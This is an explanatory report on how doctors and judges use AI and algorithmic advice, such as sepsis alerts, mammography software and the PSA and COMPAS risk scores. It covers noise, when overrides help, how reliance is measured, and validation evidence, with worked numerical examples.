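# AI Advice in Medical and Court Decisions: Reliability, Human Reliance and Bias Against Algorithms

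## How AI advice reaches doctors and judges

AI advice is a prediction, score, alert or recommendation that a computer system gives to a person who makes the final decision. In a hospital, that person is usually a doctor, and the advice may be an outline around a shadow on an X-ray or a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a criminal court, the person is a judge, and the advice is most often a risk score, which estimates the chance of an outcome such as a missed court date or a new arrest. When a doctor or judge departs from the advice, researchers call it an override.

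Researchers worry that experts may give advice less weight because it comes from a machine, which they call algorithm aversion, but also that experts may accept machine advice that is wrong. Assessing either problem requires knowing how good the advice was and how well the expert would have done alone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, separates these questions. A tool that predicts well may still predict no better than judges, and even one that predicts better may not improve their decisions.

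### Four kinds of tool

Most of the medical AI that US regulators have authorised works on images. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 onwards, though an authorisation does not mean any hospital has adopted the device. Image-reading software takes in a scan, sometimes with the patient's earlier scans. Some products, covered by the FDA's *Product Classification* for triage software, only move urgent scans forward in the queue and give no other result from the image. Others attach a score or mark a suspicious region. The output usually goes to a radiologist, but emergency physicians and neurologists also act on some triage alerts.

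Clinical warning scores use data from a hospital patient's electronic record, such as vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and nurses' observations. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes its second version, which calculates a new score for each patient every 15 minutes on a scale of 0 to 100. A higher score means more risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Above a certain score, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. Epic also makes the Epic Deterioration Index, which warns of general decline. Hundreds of hospitals use it, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*.

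American courts use risk scores mainly soon after arrest, when a judge decides on release before trial, and at sentencing. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) informs the release decision. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for arrest on a violent charge. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users. APPR is the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, and it advises them to give the scores to the defendant and both lawyers as well as the judge.

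Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) has 137 items, includes an interview and takes an hour to complete, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's profile of the tool. Its questions cover friends, family, work and attitudes as well as crime. The developer keeps the formula private. Corrections staff attach the result to the presentence report, a background document that the judge reads before sentencing. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes the risk portion as a chart with three bars for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten.

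Both court tools, the PSA and COMPAS, are simpler than what most people now think of as AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and to have been rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that its method is about as simple. The two tools still belong in this literature because a judge who receives a score faces the same choice whatever method produced it.

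Language-model assistants are the newest and least uniform kind. A language model is an AI system that produces text. A doctor types in a patient's history and symptoms and may get back a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan. Legal uses include research, summarizing documents and drafting. Usually only the person who asked sees the answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats this open-ended help separately from tools that flag something in an image. Unlike those tools, a language model need not give a score or apply a fixed cut-off, so it can mix an estimate of what is wrong with a proposal for what to do in the same sentence.

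### From a defendant's record to a judge's order

The steps are easier to separate with the older tools. A prediction estimates a fact, a recommendation names an action, and a decision is the order or report that takes effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded characteristics such as age and prior convictions. The judge's own prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is private information (facts about the case that the judge has and the tool does not) and ε stands for irrelevant influences such as fatigue. The decision comes after both predictions and may also rest on aims such as deterrence or retribution.

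Consider an invented defendant in Dane County, Wisconsin, under the rules that applied there in the late 2010s. Police arrest a 30-year-old man for shoplifting while an earlier charge against him is still open. He has one misdemeanour conviction and one felony conviction, neither of them violent. He has served a jail sentence, and he missed a court date last year. An employee in the clerk's office looks up these facts. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, set out the points that each one adds:

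| Fact in the record | Missing court | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open charge at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour and felony convictions | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Past sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Result on the printout | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

Dane County used its own separate grid to turn this prediction into a recommendation. If both scores were below 5, the grid recommended a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court that requires no payment. Otherwise it recommended cash bail. This man scored 5 for new crime, so the grid recommended cash bail. Without the old jail sentence, he would have had 6 points, a score of 4 and a recommendation for a signature bond. A county that set its cutoff at 6 would also have recommended a signature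 bond for the same scores.

That line is the threshold, and where to set it is a policy choice. PSA scoring is identical everywhere, but APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves the grid to a local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police. The team has to draw its first grid before anyone knows how often people with a given score miss court or are arrested again in that county. It also has to decide about exceptions, since someone with no record who is accused of a first-degree violent offence will score very low. APPR's current templates differ from the old Dane County grid. They match scores to levels of supervision and leave out cash bail. They also leave out detention, because state and federal law govern who may be detained.

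The judge then receives a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the judge in Dane County also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family and years in the area, or from the prosecution about the circumstances. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. Suppose the defence lawyer explains that the man missed court because he was in hospital, and the judge orders a signature bond. The PSA has no input for the hospital stay, so this override rests on private information.

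In other overrides, the judge may agree that the defendant is a 5 but tolerate more risk than the county's grid allows. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises work by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who used records from one US city to try to distinguish this motive from disagreement about the facts. The distinction matters when evaluating judges, because later arrests can reveal a bad estimate of risk but not how much risk a court should accept.

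A judge also cannot tell from a risk score whether intervening would help a particular defendant. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, yet courts often treat a high score as a reason to intervene. Cash bail prevents a new arrest for some defendants, makes no difference for others and makes matters worse for a few, and two people with the same high score can fall into different groups.

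### From an image to a report

In the German breast-screening programme, the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the software's most forceful advice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software uses each woman's four images, two of each breast, and any earlier ones to calculate one score between 0 and 1. A very low score tags the case "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. A very high score arms what the developers call a safety net, and anything in between produces no advice.

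Apart from that tag, the radiologist reads the images unaided. If she finds nothing suspicious in a case with a very high score, an alert marks the region, and she must accept or reject the alert. A second radiologist reads the same images independently. If either reports a suspicion, the case goes to a conference of at least three radiologists, which decides whether to call the woman back for further tests.

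The two thresholds here are choices that the images do not determine. They were set using earlier German screening data so that about 60% of cases would be tagged "normal" and 1.5% would be eligible for the safety net. The software in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* flags a scan at a score of 40 out of 100, because at that level it clears healthy women about as often as the average radiologist does. Epic suggested starting with a threshold of 25 for its sepsis model and let each health system choose the final figure. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the Swedish MASAI trial used the score to send high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. Lowering a threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right to call the choice normative rather than empirical.

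### Reliability, trustworthiness and reliance

Reliability, trustworthiness and reliance have separate meanings in this report, although people often use them interchangeably. Reliability is how often, and how consistently, a tool's output is right in the setting where people use it. A tool is trustworthy if it merits reliance for a stated use because its performance has been demonstrated, its limits are known and someone is answerable for its errors. Reliance is how much the tool's advice changes what a person decides. Because reliance is behaviour, a doctor who dislikes a tool may still rely on it at the end of a long shift.

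Judges can routinely disregard even a very accurate tool, and a tool can be accurate without being trustworthy. COMPAS may have predicted well for Wisconsin defendants, but an expert witness for Eric Loomis, whose sentence was the subject of the 2016 case, testified that the court did not know which population the software compared him with. A judge who lacks that information has no grounds for relying on the score, even if it is accurate.

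A tool can be trustworthy without being right most of the time. A hospital that has measured how many of its sepsis alerts are false may reasonably use them to send a nurse to the bedside, but not to start antibiotics. People can also rely on a tool that is neither reliable nor trustworthy. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, which leaves staff to act on alerts whose local accuracy nobody has checked.

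Reliance is also hard to observe. The judge who sentenced Loomis named the COMPAS result among the reasons for ruling out probation, although the presentence report included a warning against using scores to decide on incarceration. The same judge later explained that the sentence would have been identical without the score. If that is true, the judge did not rely on it. In Kalamazoo County, Michigan, two judges told the state that COMPAS information about defendants' needs had not changed their sentences but had helped them fit probation terms to the person, according to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017). These judges did rely on COMPAS, but for a narrower decision. Such accounts are weak evidence because nobody can repeat the sentencing without the COMPAS information. The German safety net avoids this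 problem because the radiologist commits to an opinion before the alert appears.

Crossing the quality of the advice with the person's response gives four outcomes:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance, or automation bias | Correct override |

The German figures fill only part of this table. Among the women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the AI viewer, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077. Those acceptances led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The 204 diagnoses count as correct acceptances. The other 337 recalled women had no confirmed cancer, so their recalls may reflect over-reliance, although the alerts only asked radiologists to take a second look. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the AI had wrongly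 tagged "normal", which counts as correctly rejecting its advice. The 1,156 rejected alerts cannot be classified because Eisemann and colleagues do not know how many of those women had a cancer that the radiologist missed both before and after the alert. They expected to need two to three years of follow-up to find out.

### Why medicine and the courts appear together

Doctors and judges both make decisions with grave consequences for other people, have wide discretion, and must answer for the result even when a machine advised them. Evidence from one setting is therefore worth considering in the other. But the comparison is limited, as the table shows, because it assumes that someone can tell whether the advice was right.

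In medicine, doctors can often check whether the advice was right, because a biopsy can show whether a suspected cancer is real and a missed tumour tends to become apparent in time. Criminal sentences can't be checked this way. As the Supreme Court of Wisconsin observed, sentencing serves several purposes and only some of them concern reoffending, so even a perfect forecast of reoffending would not yield the correct sentence. Pretrial release lies in between. Courts record missed court dates and new arrests, but a defendant in jail has no opportunity for either, and judges disproportionately detain the people they think most dangerous. In this situation, which statisticians call the selective labels problem, the decision under study determines which cases have a visible outcome. Medicine has a milder form of the problem, since a woman does not go on to a biopsy if the radiologist rejects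 the AI's alert.

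## Theory: noise, systematic error and when an override helps

Systematic error is the average amount by which a group of judgments misses in one direction, and noise is the scatter among judgments that ought to agree. Statisticians call systematic error bias, but that word also means prejudice. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described noise to Nesterak as "unwanted variability". Much of the vocabulary comes from *Noise* (2021), which Kahneman wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

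If error is measured by its square, the two parts simply add:

mean squared error = systematic error² + noise²

Each judgment's error is the group's average error plus that judgment's distance from the average judgment. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which averages to zero because distances above and below the average cancel.

Suppose the right sentence for some offence is known, which is never true in a real court. Judges' sentences average 6 months too long, with noise (standard deviation) of 12 months, so their mean squared error is 36 + 144 = 180. A tool always recommends a sentence 8 months too long. Its systematic error is larger than the judges', but it has no noise, so its mean squared error is 64. An equal average of the judge's figure and the tool's has a systematic error of 7 months and half the judges' noise, or 6 months, so its mean squared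 error is 49 + 36 = 85.

The equal average is more accurate than the judges but less accurate than the tool. The best mix puts about 89% of the weight on the tool and scores about 62, which is hardly better than using the tool alone. That result depends on the judges and the tool both being too harsh. If the tool were instead 8 months too lenient, the equal average would be off by only 1 month and would score 1 + 36 = 37, far better than either alone.

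Averaging the sentences of several judges also reduces noise, provided the judges decide independently. The average of six judges would score 36 + 24 = 60 and narrowly beat the tool, but adding more judges cannot remove the 6-month error they share. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, suggest that doctors on a cancer board record their recommendations before discussing a case, to keep their judgments independent.

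The choice to square errors gives one error of 12 months the same weight as four errors of 6 months. It also treats a sentence that is a month too long as no worse than one that is a month too short, though a defendant would disagree.

Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer, which makes it easier to study than systematic error in sentencing. An organisation can run what Kahneman and his co-authors call a noise audit, in which it gives the same realistic case to several of its professionals and looks at how far their answers differ. Executives at one insurer expected differences of about 10% between underwriters and found about 55%. But a good result is weak reassurance. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* repeats the book's warning that a lack of noise does not imply a lack of error. The invented tool, for example, would show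 no noise in an audit even though it adds 8 months to every sentence.

Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms can remove noise and counteract mental shortcuts, but accepts that they can also perpetuate discrimination through their inputs or the outcome they are built to predict. Evaluators have to check for systematic error group by group because an average can hide it. For example, a tool that is 8 months too harsh on half of all defendants and 8 months too lenient on the other half has an average error of zero.

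### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise by its source. Level noise is the difference between people's averages, as when one judge is harsher overall than another. Pattern noise is the remaining variation, as when two judges who are equally severe on average disagree about how harshly to sentence burglars and drug dealers. Here too, the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total, so a spread of 12 months could consist of 8 months of level noise and about 9 of pattern noise (64 + 80 = 144). Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing influences such as fatigue or time pressure, which would lead the same judge to decide the same file differently on another day.

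Wahid and colleagues give a medical example, in which cancer specialists outline tumours on scans before radiotherapy. One specialist may always draw larger outlines than a colleague (level noise), and specialists may respond differently to a particular type of tumour (pattern noise).

A fixed formula has none of this noise as long as staff enter the same facts, but a language model has occasion noise if it gives different answers to the same question. Even with a consistent score, the gap between harsh and lenient judges can grow if harsh judges ignore recommendations to release and lenient judges follow them. Simple rules can also reduce noise without a computer. Kahneman's example was the Apgar score, a rule for assessing newborns, which he said removes noise among physicians almost completely.

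Court and hospital records can make pattern noise look larger than it is. A judge who decides a case differently from colleagues may be responding to a fact that nobody wrote down. A noise audit avoids this problem by giving everyone the same file, but it also removes the private information that might justify a different decision.

### When an override pays

A judge deciding between 12 and 24 months can impose 18, but many decisions allow no compromise. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, make this point against colleagues who said they used both clinical judgment and statistics. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant.

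Take an AI that gives the right answer in 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a clinician who overrides it 200 times. The result depends on which cases the clinician picks:

| | No overrides | 200 picked at random | 60 hit AI errors | 120 hit AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 0 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Right advice overturned | 0 | 170 | 140 | 80 |
| Right decisions out of 1,000 | 850 | 710 | 770 | 890 |

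An override adds a correct decision if the advice was wrong and removes one if it was right, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct errors. This threshold is the same for every tool, but it is harder to reach with a more accurate one. Random overrides of this AI would correct errors 15% of the time, so the clinician's overrides have to correct errors more than three times as often as random ones. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, they would have to do so more than ten times as often.

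The clinician with 60 hits is right in 30% of overrides, twice the rate expected by chance. This clinician has information the AI lacks but still makes the decisions worse. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes the general case, in which an expert can predict less accurately than an algorithm and still have information it lacks. A hospital could benefit from those 200 doubts by using them to order second readings instead of reversing the AI's answers.

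The rule changes slightly when there are several possible answers, as with a list of diagnoses from a language model. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't change the number of correct ones, so overriding helps only if it adds more correct diagnoses than it removes.

Counting right decisions also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose a missed case is c times as bad as a false alarm, and let p be the chance that the AI is wrong in the case at hand. Changing its "no" to a "yes" prevents a missed case with probability p and creates a false alarm with probability 1 − p. The change is worth making if p × c is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently if p is greater than 1/(1 + c). Changing a "yes" to a "no" risks a missed case to avoid a false alarm, so p must be greater than c/(1 + c).

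If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless recall, a radiologist should override the AI's "no" when the chance that it is wrong is above 10%, and its "yes" only when that chance is above 90%. This weighting can reverse which of the two clinicians' overrides did more good. If all 200 overrides by the less accurate clinician changed "no" to "yes", they caused 140 false alarms but prevented 60 missed cases, which are as bad as 540 false alarms. If the more accurate clinician only changed "yes" to "no", the overrides prevented 120 false alarms but caused 80 missed cases, which are as bad as 720 false alarms.

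In court, c is disputed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that differences in leniency can reflect a preference for one kind of error over the other. A judge who detains a defendant with a 25% chance of rearrest may have estimated the risk correctly but regard a new crime as more than three times as bad as a needless detention. It is difficult to tell this judge from one who overestimated the risk, which researchers call the omitted payoff problem.

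### The broken leg

Paul Meehl was one of the main critics of overriding formulas, but he also gave the best-known defence of it. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he imagined a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that someone has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction for that person, however accurate the formula is on average. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives business equivalents, such as a supply shortage that a sales forecast does not include. A legal equivalent is a defendant who missed court because he was in hospital.

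The example is persuasive because the fact is rare, easy to verify, missing from the formula and almost decisive. Few of the facts that doctors and judges cite against a tool have all of these features. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, f(X) for the tool and g(X, U, ε) for the person, helps to show why this matters. Both fall short of the best prediction that anyone could make from X and U together, the tool because it lacks U, the private information, and the person because they misjudge the facts and react to ε, the irrelevant influences. The person predicts better than the tool only if these errors reduce accuracy less than the lack of U does.

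A tool that misses a rare fact loses little accuracy on average. Suppose a formula gives everyone a 50% chance of going to the cinema tonight, which is right for everyone except the 1 person in 200 who has a broken leg and will certainly stay at home. Missing the broken legs adds 0.25/200, or 0.00125, to the formula's average squared error. Someone who spots every broken leg avoids that error. But if that person's estimates for everyone else vary around 50% with a standard deviation of more than about 3.5 percentage points, the noise adds more error than spotting the broken legs removes.

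Getting both benefits requires leaving the formula alone unless there is a broken leg, but people tend not to do this. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products after showing them an algorithm's forecasts. Participants tended to average their own figure with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they knew anything useful, and this raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the cinema case, someone who always gives each side half the weight would put the chance for a person with a broken leg at 25%, which is much too high. On ordinary days, the same habit would make a good forecast worse by mixing in a baseless hunch. When the researchers steered participants towards using only their private information to adjust the forecast, error fell by 34%.

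Critics of overrides also reply that people see broken legs too often. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a fact that defeats the AI from the earlier example, and a doctor spots all 20. The doctor also believes there is such a fact in 98 of the other 980. If the AI is wrong as often in those 98 cases as in the rest of the 980, about 85 of the overrides overturn right advice and 13 correct errors. The doctor then makes about 798 right decisions, compared with 850 if the AI's advice were always followed.

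There is evidence for this reply, though little of what follows comes from doctors or judges. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study in which counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. A formula used only an aptitude score and the student's school record. The counsellors also had further tests, an eight-page form and an interview, yet their predictions were no better than the formula's for women and worse for men. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes, mostly from experiments with laypeople, that people typically misjudge when to depart from an algorithm. However, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports a 1998 experiment in which business students received rumours about future movements in a series of figures. They made good use of the correct rumours and quickly identified the false ones. People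 can evidently use private information, at least when they soon find out whether it was right, which judges deciding on bail rarely do.

Decision-makers also find it hard to tell private information from noise when they are making a decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi classify a defendant's remorse as private information and demeanour as a source of noise, but judges infer remorse mainly from demeanour.

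The more accurate party need not always decide alone. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that it is often more useful to ask whether human judgment can improve on the best algorithm feasible in a given setting. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) instead ask what the AI adds to what the person already knows. A judge who has read a defendant's record learns little from a high score based on the same record. If the judge treats the score as a fresh reason for detention, the record is counted twice, a mistake called correlation neglect.

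### Measuring reliance

For numerical judgments, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance there was to move:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

A judge who starts at 24 months, sees a recommendation of 12 and settles on 18 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the first judgment already matches the advice. Whether 0.5 is a good weight depends on how close it is to the best one, which was about 0.89 in the sentencing example at the start.

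For yes-or-no judgments, many studies report how often people agree with the AI, but that rate alone does not show whether they rely on it too much or too little. For example, an AI might be right in 80 of 100 cases, and two doctors might each accept its advice 80 times. One accepts all the right advice, rejects all the wrong advice and makes no errors. The other accepts 60 right and 20 wrong recommendations, rejects 20 right ones, and makes 40 errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how often people follow advice, which is the same for both doctors, from how well they tell right advice from wrong, which differs.

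As with the judge who sentenced Loomis, agreement may not involve reliance at all, so researchers need to record an opinion before they show the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance, and 20 of them did this. Even then, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nothing can be inferred about reliance from cases in which the first opinion and the advice coincide. The informative cases are the disagreements. Here are 30 of them from an invented doctor:

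| | First opinion wrong, advice right | First opinion right, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor switches to the advice | 14 | 4 |
| Doctor keeps the first opinion | 6 | 6 |
| Share decided correctly | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The 70% is the doctor's relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first opinions that right advice corrected. The 60% is the doctor's relative self-reliance, the share of right first opinions that the doctor kept against wrong advice. Both measures are needed because a doctor who always switches would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also defines a switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person moves to the advice. Here it is 18 out of 30. Like the agreement rate, it doesn't show whether the advice was right. If 8 of those switches had been to right advice and 10 to wrong advice, the fraction would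 be the same, but the doctor would have done better without the AI.

From the results in the table, a hospital could truthfully report both that AI advice improved its doctor's decisions and that the doctor did no better than the AI alone. The advice corrected 14 of the doctor's decisions and made 4 correct ones wrong, a net gain of ten. The doctor overrode the AI 12 times by keeping a first opinion, and the AI was wrong in exactly half of those cases. That is the break-even point, so the doctor with advice was right exactly as often as the AI alone.

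Studies also disagree on what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis report that the traditional definition includes cases where the first opinion, the advice and the final decision are all wrong. The two shares in the table leave these cases out, so the same data can give different rates of over-reliance. A more basic limitation for medicine and law is that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review tested novices.

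### Individual justice and individual care

Many judges and doctors reject the idea that their decisions should match their colleagues'. Kahneman said that judges see their own sense of justice as the measuring instrument, and that American judges were happier after sentencing guidelines became advisory in 2005, although noise returned to roughly its earlier level. Judges and doctors usually argue that statistics describe groups, while they have to decide about one defendant or patient. If 80% of people with a certain record reoffend, it does not follow that a particular defendant with that record has an 80% chance of reoffending.

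Grove and Meehl argue that group statistics matter even when a decision concerns one person. A patient who asks how often an operation succeeds and how many people die from it would not be satisfied if the surgeon replied that everyone is unique and percentages are beside the point. Likewise, a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette would choose a revolver with one bullet over one with five, even if he had to play only once. They concede that it is hard to decide which group to use, since a patient belongs to many groups with different recovery rates. But a doctor who relies on experience has the same difficulty, because that experience also comes from other patients.

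This is a good answer about prediction, but it does not settle what a court owes a defendant, which includes attention to the facts of the case. A tool that cannot take a hospital stay into account will consistently treat a defendant who missed court for that reason like one who had no excuse. The objection is strong here, and the error equation supports it, because the tool's mistake about defendants with a good excuse is a systematic error. The objection is much weaker as a defence of noise. If one judge excuses the missed court date and another, told the same story, does not, the outcome depends on which judge hears the case, and that is hard to describe as individual justice. The objection therefore does little to justify level noise or occasion noise.

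Pattern noise is a harder case because some of it comes from reasonable disagreement about the purpose of punishment. Kahneman's definition of noise assumes an organisation that wants its members to reach the same judgment, and he accepted that nobody wants identical film reviewers. Whether judges should be consistent, like underwriters, or free to differ, like film reviewers, depends on the role of courts, which measurement can't settle. A defendant facing prison has a strong interest in judges being consistent.

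In medicine, the individual facts are often about what the patient wants. Two patients with the same tumour and prognosis may reasonably choose different treatments because one fears the side effects more. Their doctor can accept the AI's prediction for both and still override its recommendation for one. Irlenbusch (2026) similarly argues in *Human Trust in AI* that refusing AI altogether may express a principled concern for dignity or agency and should not automatically count as irrational aversion. If researchers compare decisions only with survival or rearrest, they will record such overrides as errors unless they also ask the doctor or judge for the reason.

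## Validation studies: how reliable the tools are

A validation study compares a tool's output with what later happened. Researchers take people whose outcomes they know, such as defendants whose cases have closed, and check whether those with high scores had the predicted outcome more often than those with low scores. The developers should not have used these people's records to build the tool, because a formula fits the cases it was built on better than new ones. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, found that results also tend to look better when the sample is small or when a tool's developers are among the study's authors.

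### Ranking and stated probabilities

The usual measure of how well a tool ranks people is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is a separate measure of whether the stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk will have the outcome.

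Suppose a tool estimates the chance of sepsis for six patients. The two who develop it get 90% and 70%, and the four who do not get 80%, 60%, 50% and 40%. There are eight ways to pair a patient who develops sepsis with one who does not. The tool ranks every pair correctly except the one with 70% and 80%, so its AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. But its probabilities add up to 3.9 expected cases, and only 2 occur. The ratio of expected to observed cases is 1.95, so the tool predicts nearly twice as many cases as occur.

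Halving every probability would remove almost all of this excess and leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order. But a hospital that starts treatment above 50% would treat four of the six patients using the original probabilities and none using the halved ones. A tool with the opposite fault might give every patient a one-in-three chance, which is correct on average but doesn't help the hospital choose whom to treat.

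### Risk scores in court

In *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six tools that courts use before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the range of AUCs as 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people. These AUCs mean that, given pairs of people in which one reoffended and the other did not, most of the tools would rank about six or seven pairs in ten correctly, compared with five by chance.

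The evidence on sentencing is also thin. Fazel and colleagues looked for studies of 11 tools. They found no qualifying studies for two of the tools and only the developers' own studies for another two. COMPAS had a single large independent study. Of the 36 studies in the review, only two reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out a perfect ratio of 1.

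Two recent validations of the PSA give a better idea of what a score means to a judge. Multnomah County, Oregon, published one in January 2026 that covers 7,077 people. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, studied 10,872 felony cases from two districts of New Mexico. The table gives the share of people at each score who missed court or had a new arrest:

| PSA score | Missed court, Multnomah | Missed court, New Mexico | New arrest, Multnomah | New arrest, New Mexico |
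|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 16.8% | 15.7% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 27.2% | 19.1% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 35.3% | 36.7% | 25.9% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 50.0% | 30.1% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 43.2% | 51.5% | 32.4% | 40.4% |
| AUC | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.658 | 0.678 |

Risk rises with the score almost everywhere in the table, so PSA scores are informative. Still, most people with the highest score for new crime had no new arrest. The invented shoplifting defendant from Dane County, who scored 5 for new crime, would be in a group where about one person in three is arrested again. The PSA doesn't assign probabilities to its scores, so a court needs local data to find out how much risk a 5 represents. The result also depends on how new crime is defined. Multnomah County counted only new arrests that led to a jail booking, while New Mexico also counted new charges.

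The PSA's flag for violence is much weaker, with an AUC of 0.524 in Multnomah County and 0.584 in New Mexico. In Multnomah, 10.1% of the 485 people with a flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 5.8% of everyone else. That means about 49 correct flags, 436 false alarms and 382 violent arrests with no flag. The county does not show the flag to judges, which seems right. Violence is hard to predict partly because it is rare. Predicting no violence for everyone would have been correct 94% of the time, so plain accuracy is a poor measure.

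Researchers describe similar figures in very different words, so the figures are a better guide than the labels. Desmarais and colleagues called the pretrial tools' performance mostly good to excellent, while Fazel and colleagues called that of the sentencing tools poor to moderate. Multnomah County rates its figure of 0.633 for missed court as acceptable, but on the scale that Severson and colleagues use, anything from 0.56 to 0.63 is poor.

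### Arrests are not offences

All of these studies leave out what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem). For released defendants, they mostly count arrests or convictions, and many crimes lead to neither. Suppose 40 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence. Police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, so the records show 20 arrests in the first and 10 in the second. A tool that gave people a 20% risk in the first neighbourhood and a 10% risk in the second would look perfectly calibrated, even though people in both reoffend at the same rate.

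Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on where police patrol. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) defend the tools in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* but accept that official records contain bias. They recommend also testing the tools against convictions, filed charges or people's own reports of offending. They point out that judges without a tool rely on the same records, but this does not make the records more accurate.

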